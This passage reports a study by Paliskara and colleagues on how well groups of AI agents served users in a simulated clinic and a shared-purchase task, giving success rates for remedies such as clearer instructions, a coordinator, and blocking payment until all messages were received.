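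Paliskara and colleagues measured how well the groups served their users, not how often they broke safety rules, but some of their remedies apply to both. At a simulated clinic, better instructions alone improved results. They required agents to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. With Opus 5, the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time, without another patient losing theirs, rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. With the coordinator, it was 84.3 per cent.

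When personal assistants placed a shared order, however, the agent that paid often had not yet read the other agents' messages. Paliskara and colleagues repeated the failed Opus 5 runs without changing anything, and 45.5 per cent succeeded. Letting only a lead agent pay raised this to just 47.4 per cent. When the program blocked payment until the paying agent had received all its messages, 73.1 per cent succeeded.
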